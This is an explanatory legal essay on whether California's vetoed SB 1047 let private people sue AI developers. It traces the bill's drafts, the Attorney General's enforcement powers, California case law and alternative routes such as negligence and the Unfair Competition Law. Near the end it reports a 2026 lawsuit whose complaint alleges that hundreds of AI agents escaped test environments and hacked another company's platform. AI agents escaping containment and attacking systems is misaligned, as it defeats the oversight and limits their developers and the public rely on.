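# The claim that California's SB 1047 let anyone sue AI developers

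## The bill, the claim and what a private right of action is

SB 1047, formally the Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act, was a 2024 California bill on the safety of the most expensive AI models. State Senator Scott Wiener, a San Francisco Democrat, wrote it, the legislature passed it, and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it. The bill made the Attorney General, California's chief law officer, responsible for enforcing its rules, and it gave private people no general right to sue when a developer broke them. Some accounts wrongly say that it would have let anyone sue AI developers. The bill left in place any rights to sue that people already had under other laws, which probably explains much of the confusion.

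### What the bill required

The rules applied only to "covered models". The final text of the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024) defined these as models whose training took more than 10^26 arithmetic operations and more than $100 million of computing power at average cloud prices. Fine-tuning a covered model, which means adjusting it by training it on additional data, also created a new covered model if it used at least 3 × 10^25 operations costing more than $10 million. From 2027 a state agency would have reset the operation thresholds by regulation, while the dollar thresholds would have changed only with inflation.

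Those price floors were added later. The Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 1047 (Wiener)* (2024), an analysis for a hearing on April 2, describes a version without them, which covered any model above 10^26 operations and any model likely to perform about as well on common benchmarks. Brookings's *Misrepresentations of California's AI safety bill* (2024) explains that the floors were added because computing power gets cheaper, so a threshold based only on operations would eventually have caught smaller companies. The claim that anyone could sue "AI developers" is therefore too broad about who could be sued as well as who could sue, since most AI developers had no duties under the bill for anyone to enforce.

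Before training began, a developer that qualified had to protect the model against theft and misuse, build the capability to shut it down fully, and write a safety and security protocol describing how it would test for dangerous capabilities and when it would order a shutdown. The shutdown requirement covered only copies the developer controlled. The developer had to publish the protocol, with redactions for things like trade secrets, and show the Attorney General the full version on request. Before releasing the model, it had to assess whether the model could cause a critical harm, keep test records detailed enough for outsiders to repeat the tests, and take reasonable care to put safeguards in place. It could not release the model if an unreasonable risk of critical harm remained.

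The bill required developers, after releasing a model, to have an outside auditor check their compliance every year from January 1, 2026, have a senior officer sign an annual statement of compliance, and report any safety incident to the Attorney General within 72 hours. It separately required companies that ran large computing clusters to identify their biggest customers and find out whether those customers meant to train a covered model.

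"Critical harm" was a narrow term. It took in:

- mass casualties from a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
- mass casualties or at least $500 million of damage from cyberattacks on critical infrastructure, where the model carried out the attack or gave precise instructions for it;
- mass casualties or at least $500 million of damage from a model that acted with limited human oversight and did something that would be a serious enough crime if a person did it (one requiring intent, recklessness or gross negligence);
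- other grave harms to public safety of comparable severity.

In each case the model had to cause the harm or "materially enable" it. The definition also excluded harm from information that an ordinary person could reasonably find elsewhere. Harm from a chatbot defaming someone or giving one patient bad medical advice would not have met the definition.

Wiener introduced the bill on February 7, 2024, and the Senate passed it 32–1 on May 21. After heavy amendments in August, the Assembly passed it 48–16 on August 28, and the Senate approved the amended text 30–9 the next day. Newsom vetoed it on September 29, objecting mainly that it sorted models by size and cost and ignored how people used them. The bill never took effect, so no court has interpreted it.

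### Public enforcement and private suits

When a legislature imposes duties by statute, it also needs to decide who can take violators to court. It can give that job to a public official, who chooses which cases to bring and typically asks for a civil penalty, which the violator pays to the state. Or it can create a private right of action, which is a right under the statute for a private person to sue over a violation of it. The injured person then decides whether to sue and keeps any damages. Many statutes allow both.

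Companies care a great deal about whether only the Attorney General can sue under a law or private parties can too. An Attorney General has a limited staff and many other duties. Under a private right of action, anyone who meets the statute's conditions can sue, and plaintiffs can often join together in a class action.

California's main privacy statute, the California Consumer Privacy Act, contains an example of such a right. Under its section on data breaches, reproduced on FindLaw, a consumer whose unencrypted personal information is stolen because a business failed to keep reasonable security "may institute a civil action". The consumer can recover actual damages or a fixed sum of between $100 and $750 per incident, whichever is greater, and the state adjusts those figures from time to time. The fixed sum lets victims recover money without proving a loss in dollars, which they often cannot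 do. At the unadjusted rates, a breach affecting 100,000 people exposes a business to between $10 million and $75 million.

The same section also limits the right tightly. Before suing for the fixed sum, a consumer must give the business 30 days' notice, and the business avoids that kind of claim if it cures the violation. The right covers only these data breaches, not other violations of the privacy act. So even a real private right of action rarely means that "anyone" can sue. SB 1047 had no similar section for people harmed by an AI model.

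SB 1047 did have one small provision for private people. If a developer gagged or punished an employee for warning the authorities about a dangerous model, the employee could ask a court for a temporary order against the developer. The successor law, SB 53, is similar. *California Assumes Role as Lead US Regulator of AI*, by the law firm Latham & Watkins, describes a private right of action for whistleblowers alongside civil penalties that the Attorney General enforces.

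### When a statute does not mention private suits

Although SB 1047 did not expressly create a private right of action, a judge might still have found one in it, as judges have sometimes done with other statutes. But the California Supreme Court has made this very hard.

The leading case is the Supreme Court of California's *Moradi-Shalal v. Fireman's Fund Insurance Companies* (1988). In 1983, a driver insured by Fireman's Fund hit Parvaneh Moradi-Shalal's car. By her account, her lawyers wrote to the insurer to propose a settlement and got no reply. She sued the driver, settled, and then sued the insurer for violating a section of the Insurance Code that forbids unfair handling of claims. A bare majority of the same court had held in *Royal Globe* (1979) that people in her position could sue under that section. The court now overruled *Royal Globe*. It held that the legislature had shown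 no intent to create a private cause of action (a legal ground for suing) and that punishing violations was the state Insurance Commissioner's job. The new rule applied only to later cases, so the old one still governed Moradi-Shalal's suit.

Part of the reasoning fits SB 1047 closely. The Insurance Code contained a savings clause, a provision that leaves liability under other laws intact, and the *Royal Globe* majority had relied mainly on that clause to find a private right of action. In 1988 the Supreme Court of California sided with the *Royal Globe* dissenters, who had argued that a legislature wanting private suits would have used "clear, understandable, unmistakable terms". The court also quoted a Minnesota decision that such a clause "does not create any new cause of action". SB 1047's savings clauses also preserved existing rights and remedies, and on this reasoning they created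 no new ones.

The court also considered how the legislature's staff had described the insurance law when it was a bill. The Legislative Analyst and the Legislative Counsel, which writes each bill's official digest, had both described enforcement by the commissioner and had not mentioned a private remedy. The court called this "a strong indication" that lawmakers never meant to create one. The Legislative Counsel's digest of SB 1047 lists a civil action by the Attorney General and no suit by anyone else.

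The Supreme Court of California applied the test in *Lu v. Hawaiian Gardens Casino*, decided in August 2010. Louie Lu dealt cards at a casino that made its dealers put 15 to 20 percent of their tips into a pool for other staff. The Labor Code forbids employers to take tips and declares every tip the "sole property" of the employee who receives it. That wording made the case harder, because it seemed to imply that employees could sue to recover their tips.

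The court held that you cannot sue under that section. It looked first at the statute's wording and gave examples of language that does create a private right, such as a business law under which "any person" may bring an action to stop a violation and recover damages. The tip law had no such language. It made violations a misdemeanor and assigned enforcement to a state department. The court conceded that the phrase "sole property" suggested a right to sue, but not unmistakably, and it found no clear sign of one in the legislative history either. When neither the wording nor the history clearly shows such a right, a plaintiff faces a "heavy, perhaps insurmountable, burden of persuasion", a phrase the court took from an earlier appeal decision.

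Lu also relied on a test in the Restatement of Torts, an influential summary of American injury law. The test lets judges create a right to sue if they find it appropriate and needed to make a statute work. The Supreme Court of California declined to use the test for violations of a state statute, but added that workers might still have other remedies, such as a suit for conversion, the common-law claim against someone who takes your property.

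A private plaintiff under SB 1047 would have started from a weaker position than Lu did, because the bill named the Attorney General as the one who "may bring a civil action" and nothing in it declared that a victim owned or was owed anything. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1047 (Wiener)* (2024), an analysis for a June 18 hearing, also names the Attorney General as the official in charge of enforcement.

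Two provisions give weak support to the view that courts would have found a private right of action in the bill. Under the final text, courts were to construe the act liberally to achieve its purposes. The March draft, as the Senate Judiciary Committee summarized it, would have had a new state office prepare model jury instructions for suits by people whom a covered model had injured, so somebody involved in the drafting expected such suits. But they could equally have expected ordinary injury suits under existing law, and the provision was gone by the final version. Neither provision seems likely to have persuaded a court when the words "sole property" could not. No court ever interpreted the bill, so this is a prediction, though a fairly safe one.

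### Three statements that sound alike

People arguing about SB 1047 often switched between three statements without saying so. One was already true before the bill existed, one is true because of the bill, and one is false.

AI developers could already be held liable before SB 1047 was drafted. The Senate Judiciary Committee's list of existing laws included the Civil Code section that makes people responsible for injuries they cause through lack of ordinary care, which is the basis of negligence suits in California. Brookings pointed out that the duty of reasonable care already applied to AI developers, and argued that SB 1047 mostly spelled out what that duty meant for the largest models.

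The bill would have given the Attorney General a new power to sue over violations of its specific duties. The law firm Pillsbury summarized the penalties as up to 10 percent of the cost of the computing power used in training, and up to 30 percent for later violations. For a model at the $100 million floor, that means up to about $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones.

Apart from its provision for employees, SB 1047 has no sentence that lets private people sue, and the claim that anyone could sue under the bill would need one. Such a sentence could let everyone sue, as in the business law that the court cited in *Lu*, or only a defined group of victims, as in the privacy act.

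Suppose a covered model had given attackers precise instructions for taking down a power grid, and the attack caused $600 million in damage, including $2 million of spoiled food in one company's warehouse. If the developer had skipped its safety protocol, the Attorney General could have sued it under SB 1047. The warehouse company could have tried a negligence suit under much older law, and would have had to prove that the developer's carelessness caused its loss. It could not have sued under SB 1047 itself. A person in another city who lost nothing but was angry that the developer had skipped the protocol would have had no case, although the claim that "anyone can sue" implies that they could sue.

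## Who could sue under the bill, from first draft to final text

The warehouse company could not have sued under the earlier drafts either. The California Legislature's version history lists ten sets of amendments to SB 1047 between March 20 and August 22, 2024. The enforcement section changed a good deal over that time, but in the March, April and June drafts, as in the final text, the Attorney General brings the case. The early drafts also mentioned private people in two places, however, so someone who read only the March draft could easily have concluded that victims could sue.

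### Damages for "persons aggrieved"

Until mid-April, the draft stated that an Attorney General with "reasonable cause to believe" that someone was violating the act "shall commence" a civil action. The April 16 draft of the California Legislature's *SB 1047* (2024) changed this to "may bring", which left the decision to the Attorney General. If anything, this made things worse for victims, because the Attorney General no longer had to sue and the change gave them no right to sue for themselves.

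Under the draft, a court could order the developer to stop, or even to delete the model. It could also impose a civil penalty and grant other relief it thought appropriate, including money damages to "persons aggrieved" and punitive damages, which are extra damages meant to punish.

This looks like a private right of action because the person who gets damages in an ordinary lawsuit is the person who sued, and because legislatures often use phrases like "any person aggrieved" to describe who may sue.

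In this draft, though, the phrase described only who could receive money. The listed remedies applied "in a civil action under this section", and only the Attorney General could bring such an action. An aggrieved person could have collected damages if the Attorney General sued and won, but could not have started the case, and the draft gave them no say over whether to settle it. The warehouse company from the power grid example would have had to persuade the Attorney General to sue and to claim its $2 million, and the court would then have had to award it.

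The legislature's staff understood the draft in this way. The Senate Judiciary Committee's analysis of the March version listed damages to persons aggrieved among the remedies in a suit by the Attorney General, and its discussion of enforcement named no other plaintiff. It mentioned suits by injured people only when it listed the new state office's duties. In June, the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection repeated the passage on remedies almost word for word. This second analysis is weaker evidence than it looks, because the passage was partly out of date. It still described the penalty as a share of development costs other than labor, although the June 5 draft had changed this to a share of computing costs.

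The California Legislature's June 5 draft kept the damages for persons aggrieved but barred courts from awarding them for violations before July 1, 2025. It also barred civil penalties for violations before January 1, 2026. The drafters evidently expected the damages to cost developers a substantial amount, but they still let only the Attorney General seek them.

California's later law on companion chatbots (AI programs that people talk to for company) contains the kind of sentence missing from SB 1047. Under the California Legislature's *California § 22605* (2025), a person "who suffers injury in fact" from a violation "may bring a civil action" and recover actual damages or $1,000 per violation, whichever is greater, plus attorney's fees. By coincidence, this law is in Chapter 22.6 of the same division of the Business and Professions Code, where SB 1047 would have gone. Anyone who looks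 up that chapter today will find a private right of action from a different law.

### Jury instructions for injured people

The other phrase was in the list of duties for the Frontier Model Division, an office that the early drafts created inside the Department of Technology to review developers' safety certifications, issue guidance and advise the Attorney General on possible violations. The office also had to propose model jury instructions to the Judicial Council, which makes rules for California's courts. Until April 16, the instructions were to cover "actions brought by individuals injured" by a covered model's "hazardous capability", which was, roughly, its ability to help someone cause what the final bill called a critical harm.

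This is probably the best evidence in any draft for the claim that private people could sue, since it describes them doing so. But jury instructions explain to jurors how to decide a claim that already exists, and a jury in an ordinary negligence suit would have needed help judging whether an AI developer had been careful enough. The phrase was also in the Government Code, among the duties of a state office, while the rules on who could sue were in a different code. A legislature would be unlikely to create a major new kind of lawsuit by giving an agency a drafting task.

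The April 16 amendment removed the reference to injured individuals. The instructions were now for "actions involving violations of Section 22603", the section with the main safety duties, and the Judicial Council could choose whether to adopt them. The June 5 draft has the same wording. The new phrase didn't specify the plaintiff, so it could cover cases brought by the Attorney General as well as negligence suits in which the plaintiff cited a violation.

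The task was dropped from the bill in August, but much of its content remained. The draft instructions had to take account of how rigorous the developer's safety protocol was, how it compared with those of similar developers, whether the developer followed it, and how carefully the developer investigated the risks. The final bill gives courts a very similar list of factors that are "relevant but not conclusive" in deciding whether a developer took reasonable care.

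### The August amendments

Wiener announced a large set of amendments on August 15, and the legislature printed new versions of the bill on August 19 and August 22. Nathan Calvin's *SB 1047 August 15 Author Amendments Overview* describes the amendments one by one. Calvin was a lawyer at the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, one of the bill's sponsors, so he had a reason to present the changes as sensible compromises, but his description of the enforcement changes matches the final text.

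Several of them concern the Attorney General's powers:

- Developers would face civil penalties only for violations that caused harm or an imminent risk to public safety.
- Courts would decide on injunctions under more or less the ordinary California rules, and the bill would no longer name shutdown and deletion as possible orders.
- Developers would no longer certify their compliance under penalty of perjury, which had been the bill's only new criminal liability.
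- The Attorney General could seek penalties from auditors who knowingly misrepresented something important in a report.

The amendments also abolished the Frontier Model Division. The existing Government Operations Agency took over updating the computing thresholds, issuing safety guidance and regulating auditors, but nobody took over the jury instructions. The amendments replaced developers' duty to give "reasonable assurance" with a duty to take "reasonable care", which is closer to ordinary negligence law.

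Wiener made the changes in response to industry advice, according to the Wikipedia article *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act*. The best-known advice came from Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, which offered in a July letter to support the bill if he amended it. Anthropic mainly objected to the state punishing developers for poor precautions before anything had gone wrong, when nobody yet knew which precautions worked best. It wanted the bill to focus on holding companies responsible for actual catastrophes, and it asked Wiener to drop the Frontier Model Division. Wiener accepted only some of the company's proposals. He removed the division and the large penalties for violations that endangered nobody, but the Attorney General could still sue before a catastrophe.

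Calvin's overview does not mention removing a private right of action. Removing one would have been among the biggest concessions Wiener could offer the industry, and a sponsor trying to show how much the bill had softened would surely have listed it. It therefore seems much more likely that the July version did not contain one.

### What the final section 22606 allowed

The enforcement section of the final text begins, "The Attorney General may bring a civil action for a violation of this chapter". It then lists what the Attorney General could recover.

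The largest penalties were for violations that caused death, bodily harm, property damage or theft, or that posed an imminent risk or threat to public safety. They were up to 10 percent of the cost of the computing power used in training, or up to 30 percent for later violations, and applied only to violations from January 1, 2026. The harm did not have to amount to a critical harm, so a violation that injured one person could have been enough.

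For a model trained with $200 million of computing power, a court could order a penalty of at most $20 million (10 percent) for a first violation and $60 million (30 percent) for each later one. The bill set no overall limit on this kind of penalty, so a developer could owe up to $80 million for two violations and another $60 million for a third. A court could also order much less.

The calculation used average cloud prices at the time of training, so a company that trained on its own chips could not have reduced its maximum penalty by showing that it had paid less. Salaries, data and other expenses did not count. The April draft had counted everything spent on developing the model except labor. If the developer in the example had spent another $100 million on things other than labor, its maximum penalty for a first violation would have been $30 million under the April draft, compared with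 $20 million under the final text.

Other violations carried smaller penalties. A company that ran a computing cluster and failed to check its customers could owe up to $50,000 for a first violation and $100,000 for a later one, with a limit of $10 million for related violations. Auditors could face penalties on the same scale. The bill used an existing Labor Code penalty for whistleblower violations. The unsigned *SB 1047 Section-By-Section Summary*, which describes the August version, gives $50,000 for these violations, which does not match the final text.

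The Attorney General could also seek an injunction or declaratory relief, which is a ruling on whether the developer had broken the law. The bill let the state recover its legal fees and obtain any other relief the court considered appropriate.

Damages are the least clear item. The final text lets the Attorney General recover "monetary damages", and punitive damages under the Civil Code's general rule, but it omits the earlier words "to persons aggrieved", which were probably removed in July. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection had noted Wiener's promise to work with the Assembly Judiciary Committee to restructure the enforcement scheme. The Judiciary Committee passed the bill on July 2, according to the law firm Foley (2024), and the next amended version came out a day later.

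Without those words, the bill does not specify whose losses the damages cover or who gets the money. The section-by-section summary describes them as "civil damages to redress harms caused by violations", which suggests that they were meant to compensate victims. That seems the more natural reading, but a developer could have argued that the Attorney General could recover only the state's own losses. The warehouse company could therefore be less sure of getting its $2 million through the Attorney General under the final text than under the June draft.

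The penalties would have gone into the Public Rights Law Enforcement Special Fund, a state account, so victims would have received none of that money. Under another clause, if affiliated companies had purposely and unreasonably arranged their corporate structure to avoid liability, and this would have frustrated recovery, the court could have held all of them responsible for the full amount.

### Suing before anyone was hurt

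After the August amendments, the Attorney General could sue before any harm had occurred, although several accounts of the bill say otherwise. Calvin correctly wrote that developers would face "civil penalties" only for violations that caused harm or imminent risk, which is easy to misstate as a rule about all lawsuits.

The final text allows a lawsuit for "a violation of this chapter", whether or not the violation caused harm. The 10 and 30 percent penalties do require harm or an imminent risk of it. Suppose a developer released a model without doing the required assessment, and the model turned out to give precise instructions for attacking a power grid. The Attorney General could have sought the full 10 percent before any attack, if the court agreed that the violation posed an imminent threat.

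Without such a threat, the Attorney General could still have sued, but with fewer remedies. A developer that refused to publish its safety protocol would not have owed the 10 percent penalty, but the Attorney General could have asked a court to declare that it was breaking the law and to order it to publish. The Attorney General could have brought this case even though the order might have been hard to win. As Calvin noted, California courts grant injunctions only against wrongful acts that threaten irreparable injury.

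In the April and June drafts, by contrast, the condition about harm or imminent risk applied to injunctions but not to the percentage penalties. Without harm or an imminent risk, a developer that neglected its paperwork could have faced a penalty of millions of dollars, but the court could not have ordered it to fix the problem. The August version makes more sense because the state could step in early to correct a violation but had to save the heaviest penalties for dangerous violations.

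### Whether anyone else could have sued

The best textual argument for a private right of action in the final bill is that it says the Attorney General "may" sue, but not that only the Attorney General may. The California Legislature has included this limit elsewhere. Under *Civil Code section 1749.8.4*, for instance, penalties could be "recovered only in a civil action" by the Attorney General, and SB 53 has the same "only". One could argue that the word's absence from SB 1047 left room for other plaintiffs.

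The argument fails because, under the test from *Moradi-Shalal* and *Lu*, private people cannot sue under a statute unless the legislature clearly meant them to. The bill therefore did not need the word "only" to keep them out, and adding it would mainly have prevented arguments like this one. The word "may" replaced "shall," which would have forced the Attorney General to sue, so its purpose was to give the Attorney General a choice.

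The bill gives another reason to doubt the argument. Where the drafters wanted a private person to be able to go to court, they said so explicitly. Under the whistleblower provision, section 22607(b), an employee "harmed by a violation" could "petition a court for appropriate temporary or preliminary injunctive relief". If everyone could already sue over any violation, there would have been little point in giving employees this much narrower right.

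This provision contains a drafting error. It refers to violations of "this subdivision", meaning subdivision (b), but the prohibitions are all in subdivision (a). A court would almost certainly have read the sentence as referring to those prohibitions, especially because the June draft had cited the correct subdivisions.

The right extended beyond ordinary employees to corporate officers, and to contractors and unpaid advisers who worked on assessing or managing the risk of critical harm. All of them could also report models too small for the rest of the bill to cover, even if their employer had broken no law, as long as they had reasonable cause to believe that the model posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm.

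Employees could get only limited relief from a court under this provision. A safety engineer fired for contacting the Attorney General might have won an order reinstating her while the dispute continued. She could not have used the provision to make the company run the safety tests it had skipped, and would have had to rely on the Attorney General to sue for that.

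## What injured people could have done under other laws

People harmed by a model could not have sued under SB 1047, but they could have sued the developer under older laws and used the bill to strengthen their case. This is the best support for the claim, because the lack of a private right of action would have mattered less if private plaintiffs could win by showing that a developer had broken the bill's rules.

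Suppose the bill is in force and a developer releases a covered model without the required assessment of whether it could cause a critical harm. Attackers follow precise instructions from the model to shut down computer systems at dozens of California hospitals, causing more than $500 million in damage. One hospital cancels two weeks of operations and loses $20 million in income. Several patients there get the wrong drugs because staff cannot open their records.

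### The savings clauses and the ban on waivers

The California Legislature's final text has two savings clauses. Under section 22606(e), the enforcement section "does not limit the application of other laws". Section 22608 covers the whole act. It makes the bill's duties "cumulative", meaning that they add to duties under other law, and it preserves "any rights or remedies under existing law".

These clauses would have stopped a developer from arguing that SB 1047 had replaced ordinary injury law for large models. A developer could also have followed every rule in the bill and still lost a negligence suit. But the clauses would not have given anyone a new claim, because *Moradi-Shalal* had established in 1988 that clauses like these don't create one.

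The ban on waivers, in section 22606(c)(1), is harder to explain for anyone who denies the claim. It voided any contract term that waived a liability "arising from a violation of this chapter" or made it harder to enforce. A hospital that accepts a developer's terms of service cannot give up the Attorney General's right to sue, because that right belongs to the state. It is therefore unclear why the bill would ban waivers if customers had no claims to waive.

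The ban also covered contract terms that shift liability to somebody else, which would matter even if only the state could sue. For example, a developer might have made the hospital promise to repay any penalty that resulted from the hospital's use of the model. The ban might also have protected claims under other laws, such as a negligence suit over the skipped assessment. A developer would have argued that such a claim arises from carelessness, not from "a violation of this chapter", and it is hard to say who would have won. Either way, the ban would have protected only claims that had some other legal basis. The ban was also less unusual than it looks, since section 1668 of California's Civil Code already voids contracts that exempt people from responsibility for their own violations of law.

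### An ordinary negligence suit

The most obvious option for injured people was to sue the developer for negligence under section 1714 of the Civil Code. They would have had to prove that the developer owed them a duty of care, that it was less careful than a reasonable developer would have been, and that its carelessness was a substantial factor in causing their injuries. These rules are settled, and they applied with or without SB 1047.

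How these laws apply to AI developers is much less settled. The developer would say that criminals caused the harm and that it had no duty to protect strangers from them. But California courts do not automatically excuse a defendant because someone else committed a crime, especially if the defendant carelessly created the risk and the crime was foreseeable. The patients could argue that a developer whose model gives out instructions for attacking hospitals fits this description. They would also need to show that the instructions made a real difference to the attack.

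The hospital would have a harder time because most of its loss is income, and negligence law usually does not compensate people for purely financial losses. In 2019, the state Supreme Court ruled against businesses that had lost income because of a gas leak near Los Angeles but had suffered no injury or property damage. The hospital would have a stronger case if it could show that the attack had wrecked its equipment. It could also argue that erased data counts as damaged property, though a court might disagree.

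Patients suing a developer for negligence could find it difficult to prove carelessness, because they have to show what a careful developer would have done differently. In *The Pros and Cons of California's Proposed SB-1047 AI Safety Law* (2024), law professor Gabriel Weil described a similar problem for the Attorney General under a spring draft of the bill. He argued that it would be extremely hard to prove a developer's safety measures inadequate if nobody had yet thought of better ones.

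Weil proposed strict liability, under which a developer pays for the harm its model causes no matter how careful it was. He argued that courts could impose it under an existing doctrine on abnormally dangerous activities, such as blasting, but acknowledged that they might hesitate to put software in that category. His argument doesn't depend on SB 1047.

### The dispute over new liability

Wiener relied on existing injury law when he defended the bill. On July 1, 2024, he wrote to two opponents of the bill: Y Combinator, which funds and trains startups, and the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz. Fortune (2024) reported that Andreessen Horowitz had published its own open letter against the bill a week earlier.

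Wiener's *Response to inaccurate, inflammatory statements by Y Combinator & a16z* (2024) objected to the suggestion that SB 1047 exposed startups to a significant new risk of lawsuits. He wrote that developers of any size could already be sued under tort law, the general law of injuries, if their models contributed to harm. "Any harmed party" could bring such a suit, whereas only the Attorney General could sue under SB 1047. He called the bill's liability "profoundly smaller and more narrow" than existing liability.

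Andreessen Horowitz (2024) replied on August 2 that the bill created new civil liability. It argued that existing liability was limited because contracts govern most use of software, and courts often refuse to let one party to a contract sue the other in negligence over purely financial losses. It cited *Sheen v. Wells Fargo* (2022), in which the California Supreme Court rejected a borrower's claim that his bank had negligently handled his requests to change his loan. The firm also listed what SB 1047 would add, including safety protocols, outside audits, percentage-based penalties and shutdown orders.

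I think each side was right about something different, and the hospital example shows where.

 

If the hospital was the developer's customer, its contract with the developer could well have blocked a negligence claim for lost income, so Wiener's "any harmed party" was too broad. But the rule in *Sheen* would not have blocked the patients' claims, because they had signed nothing and had suffered physical injuries. Andreessen Horowitz was also right that SB 1047's duties and penalties were new.

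Wiener also understated the Attorney General's power. He wrote that the state could sue only if a catastrophe had occurred, but under the June draft the percentage penalties did not require any harm.

The two sides did not disagree about who could sue. Andreessen Horowitz had a strong incentive to list every new liability, but the only enforcer it named in that part of its letter was the Attorney General.

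### Using the bill to prove carelessness

SB 1047 would probably have helped the patients most by producing evidence. Their lawyers could have compared the published versions of the developer's safety protocol and audit report with what the company did. They could also have asked for its test records in discovery, the stage before trial when each side has to hand over relevant evidence. The bill exempted unredacted protocols and audit reports from public records requests, but this only limited what people could get from the state.

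The bill's list of factors for judging reasonable care, such as whether the developer followed its own protocol, might also have helped injured people who sued under other laws. The list applied to the care "required in Section 22603", so judges in ordinary negligence suits would not have had to use it, though some might have. It could equally have helped a developer whose precautions were better than its competitors'.

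Negligence per se would have given the patients a more powerful tool. Under section 669 of the Evidence Code, a court presumes that a defendant was careless if:

- the defendant violated a statute or regulation;
- the violation caused death or injury to a person or property;
- the injury resulted from the kind of event that the law was meant to prevent;
- the victim belonged to the group that the law was meant to protect.

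The developer can rebut the presumption by showing that it did what a sensible person trying to obey the law would have done. It is settled that the presumption only helps to prove carelessness. Plaintiffs must already have a negligence claim, so section 669 would not have turned SB 1047 into a private right of action.

The patients could easily have proved the violation, because the developer skipped the assessment. A cyberattack on dozens of hospitals also looks like the kind of event the bill was meant to prevent. If the attack had hit only one hospital, the developer could have argued that the bill covered catastrophes, not smaller crimes. It might also have argued that a law protecting the general public does not protect any particular group, though that argument seems weaker when the law concerns public safety.

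Causation would probably have been the hardest part to prove. The patients would have had to show that a proper assessment would have revealed the danger, and that the developer would then have fixed the model or held it back. The hospital would also have had to meet section 669's requirement of injury to a person or property, and lost income may not count as either.

The presumption of negligence would have helped plaintiffs only with duties that are easy to check, such as doing an assessment or publishing a protocol. Several of the bill's main duties instead required "reasonable care", and a plaintiff who proves that a developer failed to take it has already proved negligence and doesn't need the presumption. The August switch to that standard therefore probably made negligence per se less useful to private plaintiffs.

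All of this is prediction. No court ever had to decide how SB 1047 fitted with section 669.

### Borrowing the bill under the Unfair Competition Law

The Unfair Competition Law comes closest to making the claim true. As the law firm Seyfarth explains, it prohibits business practices that are "unlawful", "unfair" or "fraudulent". The "unlawful" part lets a plaintiff treat a violation of another statute as unfair competition, even if that statute does not let private people sue.

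In *Stop Youth Addiction v. Lucky Stores* (1998), a company accused a supermarket chain of selling cigarettes to minors, which the Penal Code forbids. The Penal Code gave the company no right to sue, but the California Supreme Court held that it could sue under the Unfair Competition Law. The company did not need to have lost anything itself, because at the time anyone could bring such a case on behalf of the public.

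California's voters changed that rule in 2004 by passing Proposition 64. A private plaintiff must now have suffered an actual injury and "lost money or property" because of the practice, so someone who is merely angry about a skipped safety assessment does not qualify. Under the old rule, the claim that "anyone can sue" would have been nearly right about SB 1047, although the right to sue would have come from a different law.

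Plaintiffs could still borrow other laws as the basis for Unfair Competition Law claims. In *Rose v. Bank of America* (2013), customers accused the bank of violating the Truth in Savings Act, a federal law on what banks must disclose to depositors. Congress had repealed the part of the act that let depositors sue, but the Supreme Court of California let the customers base an Unfair Competition Law claim on violations of the act. According to The UCL Practitioner's blog post *Supreme Court reconfirms broad scope of UCL's "unlawful" prong* (2013), a plaintiff can borrow practically any state or federal law, whether or not that law itself lets private parties sue.

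Plaintiffs cannot borrow a statute if the legislature specifically meant to rule out private suits. But the law firm ZwillGen (2013) notes that a statute does not block a claim merely because it does not itself let people sue.

SB 1047 would probably have passed this test. It named the Attorney General but did not exclude anyone else, so the absence of the word "only" matters more here than it did in the argument for a private right of action. The savings clauses would also have helped. Landsberg and McCallum, in *CA Supreme Court Upholds Borrowed UCL Claim Under Federal Law*, point out that *Rose* rested at least partly on a savings clause in the federal act. Although a savings clause cannot create a right to sue, it can preserve one that the Unfair Competition Law already provides. The developer would have answered that the legislature deliberately gave enforcement to a public official.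 That argument seems too weak to overcome *Rose*, but a court could have accepted it.

The hospital could have met the standing rule by showing that the skipped assessment led to its loss. The patients might have met it by pointing to their extra medical bills. Neither would have received much money, because private plaintiffs under this law can obtain only injunctions and restitution. Restitution means giving back what the defendant took from the plaintiff, and the hospital's $20 million never went to the developer. If the hospital had paid $100,000 for access to the model, it might have recovered some of that. The patients had paid the developer nothing, so they could have recovered nothing for their injuries.

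An injunction would have been more useful. The hospital could have asked a court to order the developer to carry out the assessment before it continued to offer the model. That would in effect have been private enforcement of SB 1047, and people who made the claim could fairly have cited it. But only people who had lost money or property could have sought such an order, and they would have sued under an existing California statute, using SB 1047's new duties as grounds.

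### Private suits without SB 1047

Since Newsom vetoed SB 1047, private plaintiffs have sued AI developers under the Unfair Competition Law. On November 12, 2026, Public Citizen and three other nonprofits sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI division in San Francisco. Claims Journal's *OpenAI, Google, Anthropic Hit With Lawsuit Seeking Halt to Frontier AI Development* (2026) reports that the nonprofits want a court to bar the companies from developing more advanced models. They argue that the companies' practices create a public nuisance, which is a harm to public health or comfort.

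Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026), which the nonprofits filed together, opens by alleging that in July 2026 hundreds of AI agents escaped from OpenAI's protected test environments and hacked another company's online platform. It also quotes the companies' own leaders warning about catastrophic risks.

As the complaint's title suggests, the nonprofits are asking for an injunction, not damages. They will also have to show that they lost money or property. The state Supreme Court made this easier for organizations in 2023, when it held in a case against the insurer Aetna that staff time spent responding to a harmful practice can count as such a loss. A judge is very unlikely to stop an entire industry's research on this basis, but the nonprofits did not need SB 1047 to file the case. If the bill had become law,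 they could also have tried to base their claim on violations of the duties it imposed.

Customers can also sue over more ordinary complaints. Law360's *Anthropic Can't Ditch Ad Fight Over Claude Usage Rates* describes a proposed class action that accuses Anthropic of misleading buyers about how much they could use the expensive versions of its chatbot. A federal magistrate judge in California narrowed the case but let it continue.

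SB 53, the successor law, may make suits like these easier to bring. Lily Li, founder of the law firm Metaverse Law, told the IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, that consumers could use the safety disclosures SB 53 requires as evidence of unfair or deceptive practices. For example, if a developer publicly promises to run certain tests and then skips them, a customer who paid for the product because of that promise might have a claim. Li described the disclosures as leading to "private rights of action", but the right to sue would come from consumer protection law, not SB 53.

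## Who made the claim, and what later laws say

No prominent opponent of SB 1047 is known to have said in 2024 that the bill would let private people sue. Somebody may well have said it on a podcast or in a social media post, but it does not appear in the main opposition letters or in two lists of false statements about the bill. The clearest example, from an online encyclopedia in 2026, is milder than the claim that anyone could sue.

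### What people said about private suits in 2024

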